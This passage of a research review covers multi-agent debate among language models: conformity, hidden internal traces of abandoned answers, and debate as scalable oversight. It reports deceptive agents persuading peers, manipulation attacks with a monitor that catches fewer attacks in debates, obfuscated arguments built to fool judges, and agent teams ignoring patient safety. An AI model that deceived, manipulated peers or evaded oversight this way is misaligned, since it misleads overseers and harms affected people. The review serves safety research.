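Giving more weight to agents that report high confidence would have done little to stop popular but wrong answers from winning in these teams. Before any exchange, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was at most 0.17. Ministral's debating agents reported an average confidence of 98.1% on GSM-Hard but were right 14.4% of the time. Debate made confidence even less useful. On MMLU-Hard, correct Qwen agents were 4.2 points more confident than incorrect ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points more confident after debate.

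Another remedy is to start with more varied answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and initial agreement among Qwen agents on GSM-Hard fell from 58.4% to 49.5%. By round three, agreement had risen to 82.5%, and accuracy was barely higher than at the lower temperature (59.3% versus 58.8%).

### What remains inside an agent that has yielded

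We can't tell from an agent's new answer whether it found the others' case convincing or merely went along. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence in the models' internal activity. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, which they call the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain, the bridge, and then to Madrid.

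They kept only questions that the model could answer alone, one step at a time and as a whole. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain at any point. (Agents rarely yielded on capitals, in fact. Nearly all the yielding came on questions about people's birthplaces and about universities.)

Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens as the agent began its second answer. This tool uses activity partway through a model to estimate which words the model is preparing to produce. They measured how often the bridge was among the top 100 candidates and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity of the same kind. They repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

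| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Yielded, first answer hidden | Bridge reading, visible | Bridge reading, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The bridge readings cover only agents that yielded. They measure how much more often the original bridge appeared among the top candidates than the unrelated entity did, so a reading of 0.85 means 85 percentage points more often. So in three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's wrong answer were still computing the first step toward the right one. In Llama, the difference was negligible unless the agent's own first answer was hidden.

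A trace of this kind doesn't establish that the agent still believes its first answer. The model may be working out the bridge again from the question, which is still in its prompt, and the bridge behind the peers' wrong answer was also detectable. Ni and Zou tested whether the original bridge still affected the answer by artificially strengthening its signal. The agent's first answer then became the most likely continuation in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. Strengthening the original bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A weak trace also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was persuaded. The trace nearly vanished in three models when a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

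Ni and Zou tried to recover the lost answers by counting these hidden votes instead of the stated ones, in unscripted debates among three copies of each model. After the first exchange, the stated majority was right at least as often as the hidden one in all four models, for example 76% against 71% for the smaller Qwen. In later rounds, the hidden votes did better only for the larger Qwen, whose stated accuracy fell to 30% and then partly recovered to 44%. The cause of that drop is unknown, but conformity doesn't explain it. Of 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's.

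Unscripted debates also produced few agents that needed correcting. On facts the models knew, 29 Llama agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one after the first exchange, as did between two and six agents from each of the other models. Having three peers repeat the same false statement is a harsher test than most real debates.

### Keeping first answers private

A common proposal is to collect each agent's first answer in private so that peers can't influence it. That is sensible, but the agent should probably still be able to see its own answer. When its answer was hidden, the smaller Qwen yielded on 89% of questions, up from 8%. Llama yielded less when its answer was hidden, so this doesn't hold for every model.

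A stricter version of the proposal would take a vote on the agents' private first answers and ignore everything after. That would have helped Ministral on GSM-Hard, where the team's accuracy fell from 27.7% in round one to 20.7% after the debate. It would have hurt Qwen. In round one, only 39.7% of questions had a correct answer from any Qwen agent, so no vote on those answers could have matched the 58.8% accuracy that Qwen reached through debate. Letting agents revise in private and then vote beat both debate and a vote on first answers for both models.

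The point at which peers went wrong also made a large difference to Ni and Zou's agents. When the peers stated the right bridge and erred only afterwards, the share of Llama agents that yielded dropped from 90% to 8%, and no agent of the smaller Qwen yielded, but Gemma's share barely changed, at 24%. Because the peers had also introduced a correct premise, it's unclear how much the form of the argument contributed. Still, the results suggest that agents are easier to mislead when peers give a wrong answer without showing their reasoning.

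### Arguing without changing position

Other agents hardly change their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave committees of two or three newer models 50 survey questions about politics and society, which have no right answer. Before each turn, Qian told the speaker to seek common ground or to stress-test the other side's position, or gave no instruction about tone. The speaker then wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with its peer, and restated its own choice.

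Tone strongly affected how often the models said they agreed, but they rarely changed their choices. They labelled 71% to 96% of their replies as strong agreement when told to be friendly, and 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. In the two-member debates, they switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Over a whole debate, they ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

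Qian also tested a popular remedy for groupthink, using different models, with committees that combined GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling. Under hostile instructions in two-member debates, these members expressed qualified disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model, but they switched options no more often. Secretly ordering one member to oppose the other also had little effect. The recipient changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order.

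That doesn't rule out mixed teams for factual questions, where one model may know something that another doesn't. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, strong agents did persuade weaker partners. Qian suggested giving members different information or tools instead of relying on different models, but did not test this. The gains that Pitre and colleagues saw from access to documents are consistent with this suggestion.

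These committees look far steadier than the teams of small models, but the two setups differ in many ways, including the models, the questions and the size of the groups. The steadiness may come partly from each agent seeing its own first answer. Qwen3.8 gave the option it later chose a probability of 45.9% before answering, and 93.0% once its answer was in the prompt. Qian attributes this increase to having answered, not to the debate. Since the questions have no right answers, we also can't tell from the study whether an agent resists only bad arguments or all arguments.

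Members rarely switched options, but when a peer pushed back and the member then reported strong agreement with the pushback, it switched in 55% to 100% of cases, although each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such cases. Reported strong agreement was therefore a much better sign of a real change than a friendly tone.

### One unsafe or hostile participant

In all these experiments except the scripted ones, every agent was trying to give a good answer. Two studies from 2024 added a bad participant to the group. The models they used are long out of date, but later work took up the questions they raised.

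*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) paired a safety-trained Llama 2 model with a version that had lost its safety training and was given a prompt encouraging harmful replies. Both responded to requests designed to draw out harmful answers, read each other's responses and revised their own twice. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was offensive. The harmful agent's average score fell from 0.620 to 0.426, so the safer partner seemed to make its responses less offensive.

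When the harmful agent revised its responses alone, its score fell from 0.621 to 0.527, about half as much as it did in the debate. The same debate also made the safer agent more harmful, raising its score from 0.279 to 0.358. In one pair of older GPT models, a neutral agent's score rose from 0.198 to 0.671 after it debated a harmful one, and the harmful one got worse too. Whether contact between a safe and an unsafe model helps depends on which of them is more easily influenced.

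To study deliberate deception, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, set up groups of three copies of one model, gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. The group took a majority vote after each round. The hostile agent votes for the wrong answer from the start, so any fall in accuracy after round one comes from persuasion.

GPT-3.5 and three open models lost 8.6 to 29.6 percentage points of accuracy between the first and third rounds, depending on the model and the questions. GPT-4o lost only about six points on two sets of questions and gained on the other two. But when the hostile GPT-4o agent drafted several arguments and used the most persuasive one, GPT-4o went from gaining 2.6 points on TruthfulQA to losing five.

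Amayuelas and colleagues tested one to nine rounds of debate on TruthfulQA and found that agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even with more rounds to reconsider. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall because one deceptive agent has less weight in a larger vote, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. Warning the agents that someone might try to mislead them helped most of the models but not all of them.

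### Whether better reasoners resist better

GPT-4o's relative firmness raised the possibility that stronger models would solve the problem. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tested eight models in five settings, including a debate. One agent played its normal role while trying to manipulate the others into a specific harmful act. In the debate, these acts mostly involved spreading false information or sowing distrust among the agents. The researchers gave each agent the hostile role in turn and counted an attack as successful if it worked from at least one position.

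Qwen3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, resisted best. In the debate setting, attacks succeeded against it 13% of the time, compared with between 44% and 74% for the other seven models. Being larger did not by itself protect a model, since attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the small Llama and 74% against the large one.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because the hostile agent always ran on the same model as its targets. A larger model may be both harder to manipulate and better at manipulating others, and Qwen3's low figure could partly reflect a weak attacker. But Qwen3 was able to attack effectively in other settings. In travel planning, where agents make bookings and send messages, attacks against Qwen3 succeeded 94.6% of the time, the highest rate of any model. Careful reasoning may help an agent reject a false claim without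 helping it refuse a harmful action that looks like part of its job.

Nöther and colleagues also added a monitor, an agent whose only task was to read the messages and stop the session if another agent seemed hostile. In the four models they report, it cut successful attacks by 27% to 63% overall, but by only 10% to 33% in debates. Debates may be harder to monitor because a hostile agent and an honest but mistaken one can write very similar messages.

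### When nobody objects

Groups can also go wrong without any hostile member or persuasive argument. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but followed ethical standards less closely. Agents working on narrow subtasks overlooked the wider constraints, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

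In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why agents give way to wrong or hostile peers. They studied teams of Anthropic's Claude models that built things together instead of debating, but the study is relevant here because it tested discussion and mutual criticism as safeguards. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

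A single agent usually favoured safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap didn't simply grow with capability.

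A shared group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, worked for three of the five models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, although for one model it closed the gap only partly on the news task.

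Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to label from the transcripts whether anyone in a team had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, which may explain why criticism fell short. Agents that did notice a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, and testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. On the news task the link was much weaker, and clear for only one model.

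## Why arguing before a judge should favour the truth, and where the proofs stop

In an answer-sharing debate, an outnumbered agent can give up the right answer under pressure from the others. In a judged debate, such as the game Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, it only has to convince the judge. This should favour the honest side, because a false conclusion drawn from true premises needs at least one false step, and the opponent can win by showing the judge that step. An honest debater should be able to answer every challenge, since a true conclusion can have an argument with no false steps.

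In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply has to answer the point just made, so a debater that switches to Hawaii loses. The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, the result of that path shows which side the whole tree supports.

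### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

The same idea can be stated exactly when the dispute is about a calculation. Suppose an account has 1,024 transactions and the proposer states the wrong closing balance because it misapplied transaction 700. The judge can add one transaction to a balance but does not have time to add all 1,024.

In each round, the proposer states the balance halfway through the disputed transactions, and the critic says which half contains the error. The balance after transaction 512 is right, so the critic chooses the second half. The balance after transaction 768 is wrong, so the critic chooses transactions 513 to 768. After ten rounds, only transaction 700 is left. The judge adds it to the balance after transaction 699, which both sides accept, and gets a different balance from the proposer's.

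The proposer can't hide the error by giving a false balance at a midpoint, because that only moves the error into the earlier half. Some stretch always begins with a correct balance and ends with a false one. Each extra round doubles the length of calculation the judge can settle, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million steps. But the method works only if the critic can identify which of the stated balances are wrong.

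### What more rounds buy in theory

To get a general result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without any debate, the judge can answer only questions it can work out for itself. If one agent may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a workable timetable exists. With a reply from an opponent, the test becomes

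$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that the first agent has some statement $x$ that makes the judge $H$ accept its answer to question $q$, whatever reply $y$ the opponent gives. Each further statement adds another layer to the formula. Theorists generally believe that each layer brings in new problems.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question and the debaters play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A computer needs to store only the line of play it is examining, but it may have to examine an enormous number of them.

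In this theory, extra rounds let the same judge settle harder questions. They don't make the debaters any more skilled. The theorem also makes strong assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes.
- The judge applies a checking procedure suited to the problem and never makes a mistake.
- Debaters can choose which evidence to reveal but cannot forge it.

The halving method also works only if every step has one definite result. Irving and colleagues call the whole comparison an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also doesn't account for people's systematic errors.

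The judge's reading time, at least, turns out not to be a serious obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. The proposer writes down every intermediate result, and the critic either accepts the work or gives the location of one error. For a calculation made of $s$ elementary logical operations, the judge needs at most

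$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, which cover the location, the disputed result and the two inputs to it. A million operations would take about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that any problem debate can settle efficiently needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Their method shows that many rounds are sometimes unnecessary. In the account example, the proposer could write out all 1,024 balances and the critic could name transaction 700, which gives the same information as ten choices between two halves. Halving is worthwhile when the calculation is too long to write out. Either way, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

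### The image experiment of 2018

Language models were too weak in 2018 for a serious test in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only four or six pixels of it. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

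| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit in advance had a large effect. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and it could switch digits to suit the pixels already shown.

Comparing debate with random pixels overstates the benefit of having an opponent. In the debates, an honest agent chose half the pixels, and when the liar committed to one digit, the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten. The liar also had an advantage, because it won if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked. The debaters used a search program that tried thousands of continuations against the judge itself, rather than learning to argue. The experiment is therefore an early check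 on near-optimal play in a game where nobody can forge evidence, and we can learn little from it about language models.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debates between people revealed a more serious problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which of the many steps is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

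Their simplest example uses an enormous number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none and splits this into two claims, that no factor lies below some value $X$ and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But a debater that could always tell which one to attack would be able to find the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

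This removes the whole advantage of halving. A critic that knows the closing balance is wrong, but not where the error is, has to guess which half to choose each time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of finding the error by picking one transaction at random.

The judge can't reject every long argument whose critic claims it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same of a sound argument. Checking a few steps rarely reveals which kind of argument it is, because the checked steps will all be correct in a sound argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one.

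Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime-number trick to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that searching for factors is much harder than running the quick test. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

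This evidence consists of worked examples, and Barnes and Christiano did not test systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. But the mathematical point doesn't depend on physics. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have written out and checked in full.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design a form of debate that works within this limit. The proposer carries out the task and writes down every step in a form a person could check. The critic reads all the steps and can stop at any it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Because each step is easy to check on its own, an honest critic needs only about as much computation as the task itself, even if a dishonest proposer has unlimited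 computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

People disagree, so a second version treats human judgement as a probability. In one example, the proposer reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because its methods are flawed. The proposer must predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If the critic objects, the judge asks human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

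Many small errors of this kind could add up, so the second version works only for tasks that tolerate them. In such a task, shifting the probability of every human judgement by at most $\delta$ shifts the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$, where $K$ doesn't depend on the length of the task. The required number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so it doesn't depend on the length of the task either, but it may be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K = 1$ requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the one disputed step. The theorem establishes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't show that collecting them would be feasible.

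The need to write out the whole argument is probably the bigger limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own calculation can be short while the version a person could check is too long for the model to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, and the obfuscation problem returns.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

To make partial exploration safe, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the critic has to do. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, never has to find a flaw and only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. The debate runs as follows:

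1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the original claim would then be true.
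5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat. At the bottom level, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

With $k$ levels still to go, the prover receives

$$\rho^{-k}\, a_k\, (v_k - \hat p_k)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's probability for the claim, $v_k$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and $a_k$ is 1, −1 or 0 depending on whether the prover called the probability too low, too high or about right. The number $\rho$ measures how fragile an argument the protocol will tolerate. The prover also gets a small initial reward that depends on how much probability the estimator gives to its answer.

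Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 30%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. A prover that says 30% is too low gains 0.6 on average, before the weighting. The estimator can avoid this loss by keeping its probabilities consistent. But if they are consistent and wrong, human judgement will expose the error at the bottom level, where the payoffs are largest.

Now suppose that a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim a 0% chance. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover therefore can't gain by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in general that the estimator can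 produce probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. This takes somewhat more computation than the prover uses, and the extra computation rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split.

The drawback of this protection is that the protocol rejects a true claim when all the arguments for it are fragile. An estimator can defeat such an argument, even a correct one, by casting a little doubt on every part. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If the claim needed all of 99 studies to be right, $\rho$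 would be 99.

An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. A prover that always answers wrongly can expect almost nothing. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, the honest prover's minimum expected payoff is 1/4,096, while a single payoff at the bottom level can be close to 1. I suspect that such a small advantage would be hard to detect during training among much larger random swings in payoff.

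The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects. The corrected guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions and requires an estimator that has adapted to the prover it faces.

### Sampling the subclaims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both of these restrictions with a simpler game. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic can win immediately by showing that the split is more fragile than $\rho$ allows. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the proposer must defend it in the same way. A person judges the final subclaim.

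Suppose a claim depends on what most of 99 papers found. If the proposer says that two thirds support it when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it must be listed wrongly, so checking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing an error. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single wrong listing could overturn the result, and the critic wins by pointing out how narrow the margin is.

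Over $d$ levels, the critic exposes a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean examining $99^3 = 970{,}299$ of them. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and each side does best by playing honestly, whatever the other does.

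Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of repetitions by $\rho$. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can consult human judgement only by asking questions, with no access to how people reach their answers. Within this framework, if every argument for a claim is fragile, better debate rules can't make the claim easy to check.

The critic in this protocol needs little skill. It has to understand how the argument fits together but not which parts are true, so the procedure resembles a random audit more than a debate. Li and colleagues note that Chen, Kalai and Xi have a related method that uses no opponent, for calculations that can withstand some errors. Li and colleagues leave open whether a critic as capable as the proposer could do better than sampling. The proof also assumes that the proposer can answer every subclaim and that humans judge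 the lowest-level subclaims correctly.

### Debaters that have to learn how the judge decides

The proofs so far assume that the debaters know how the judge reaches a verdict. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that know only a set of rules the judge might be following. The debaters hold a series of debates and learn the verdict after each one, but never the true answer. The paper measures performance by how many wrong answers the proposer gives across the series.

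One of their examples shows how a proposer can keep winning with a wrong answer. The debate is about a single yes-or-no question, and the proposer has two possible arguments. The judge always reaches the truth if the proposer uses the sound argument, but accepts whatever the critic replies if the proposer uses the unsound one. If the proposer starts by chance with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, and the critic agrees, the proposer wins, has no reason to change, and gives the wrong answer in every later debate. The chance of this start is one in four, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, even though the proposer loses an average of at most 1.5 debates.

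A critic might agree with the proposer because its objective is badly chosen. If the objective is to minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, since a proposer with the right answer and a sound argument would beat it every time. Lechner and colleagues suggest scoring the critic only on debates it could have won. The critic then has a reason to contradict the proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however long the series of debates.

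In another example, opposing debaters can still get half the answers wrong even with this improved objective, while two debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case.

Errors by the judge can make learning much harder. For any dimension $d$, there are cases where $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct answers, $k$ false labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus a term that matters less as $k$ grows. The cases are specially constructed, so we can't infer from them how often real debaters would run into the problem. But they show that a proof about the best way to play against a known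 judge doesn't guarantee that debaters will learn to play that way.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and trained the estimator directly on labels marking which subclaims were true.

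Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample transcript from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies, in which agents exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stop giving useful information. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the prover barely learned. Its behaviour stayed almost as close to the original model's as when training began, so it seems unlikely that it had learned a new way to exploit the estimator.

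The main training run was also very short. It lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so the prover had at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, and runs with three and eight billion parameters did have similar results. But eight billion parameters is still small for this task, and that run lasted only 120 iterations.

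The judge at the bottom level was another weak point. Guan and Hou used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of people, with a majority vote over several checks. They report that the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. A prover would struggle to learn from such rewards even if the rules of the debate were perfect.

The theorem assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim, that arguments are stable and that judgement is reliable. This experiment probably met none of those conditions, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how hard they are to meet in practice. It also didn't test resistance to obfuscated arguments, because the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou recommend making the judge's signal reliable and training the estimator on well-formed subclaims before letting the two models train against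 each other.

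## Language models as judges: when a critic helps

Guan and Hou tried to train two models against each other. A simpler kind of experiment involves no training. A strong model argues, a weaker model judges in place of a human supervisor, and the researchers count how often the judge is right. These experiments can show whether a debate between existing models gives a judge anything useful, but not how debaters would behave after learning from thousands of verdicts.

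### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether debate seems to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. The most basic baseline is the judge's unaided answer, and a debate helps the judge only if it improves on that.

Consultancy can be a weak or a strong baseline, depending on who picks the consultant's side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses both versions. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. On questions with no hidden text, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84%.

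A debate after which the judge is right 70% of the time would therefore beat assigned consultancy but lose to open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues use the assigned version to simulate a worst case, in which people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones and so reward a model equally for both. They acknowledge that assigned consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

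*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early success. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Each debate lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round.

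Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with debate, 54% with assigned consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges did better in all three conditions, at 88%, 78% and 60%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Much of this gain may have come from finding evidence rather than from arguing. Suppose the question is why a character abandoned her ship, and the story includes a sentence about the air failing. A debater that quotes this sentence has almost answered the question. The judge might have done equally well with a search engine and no opposing debater.

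Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotations or the arguments. Model judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater could lie about a story that the judge had never read. They were most accurate with quotations alone, since adding arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more ways to be persuasive.

More rounds didn't help model judges either. They were most accurate after one or two rounds. As debates continued to six rounds, GPT-3.5 became significantly worse, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that pointing out flaws in the opponent's case, the main thing a debate is supposed to add, may give no advantage on these questions.

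When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. A supervisor checking a long proof or a research plan may have nothing comparable to a quotation that a program can match to the source.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

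Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions to separate argument from retrieval. Only three of the sets had an article that the judge couldn't see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges. When the article was hidden, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone. But all four did best when they could read the article themselves.

Without hidden text, debate still beat assigned consultancy, but compared with answering alone, it helped some judges and not others. On five sets of text questions, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, with a p-value of 0.037. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.) For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging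 debates between copies of itself, did worse than it did alone. Cutting the debates from three turns to one had no significant effect.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, the judge mostly agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions without hidden text, these two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy.

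A reading of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong suggests why. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this information. Weaker model judges also failed to correct their judgments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

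### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when a judge does use what it hears. Their debates run as follows:

1. The proposer, a strong model, writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether it is correct.
3. The two give speeches in two rounds, each writing without seeing what the other is writing in that round.
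4. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct.

The critic acts more like a reviewer than an opponent. It can agree with the solution, and both debaters can win. It loses if it objects to a correct solution that the judge accepts.

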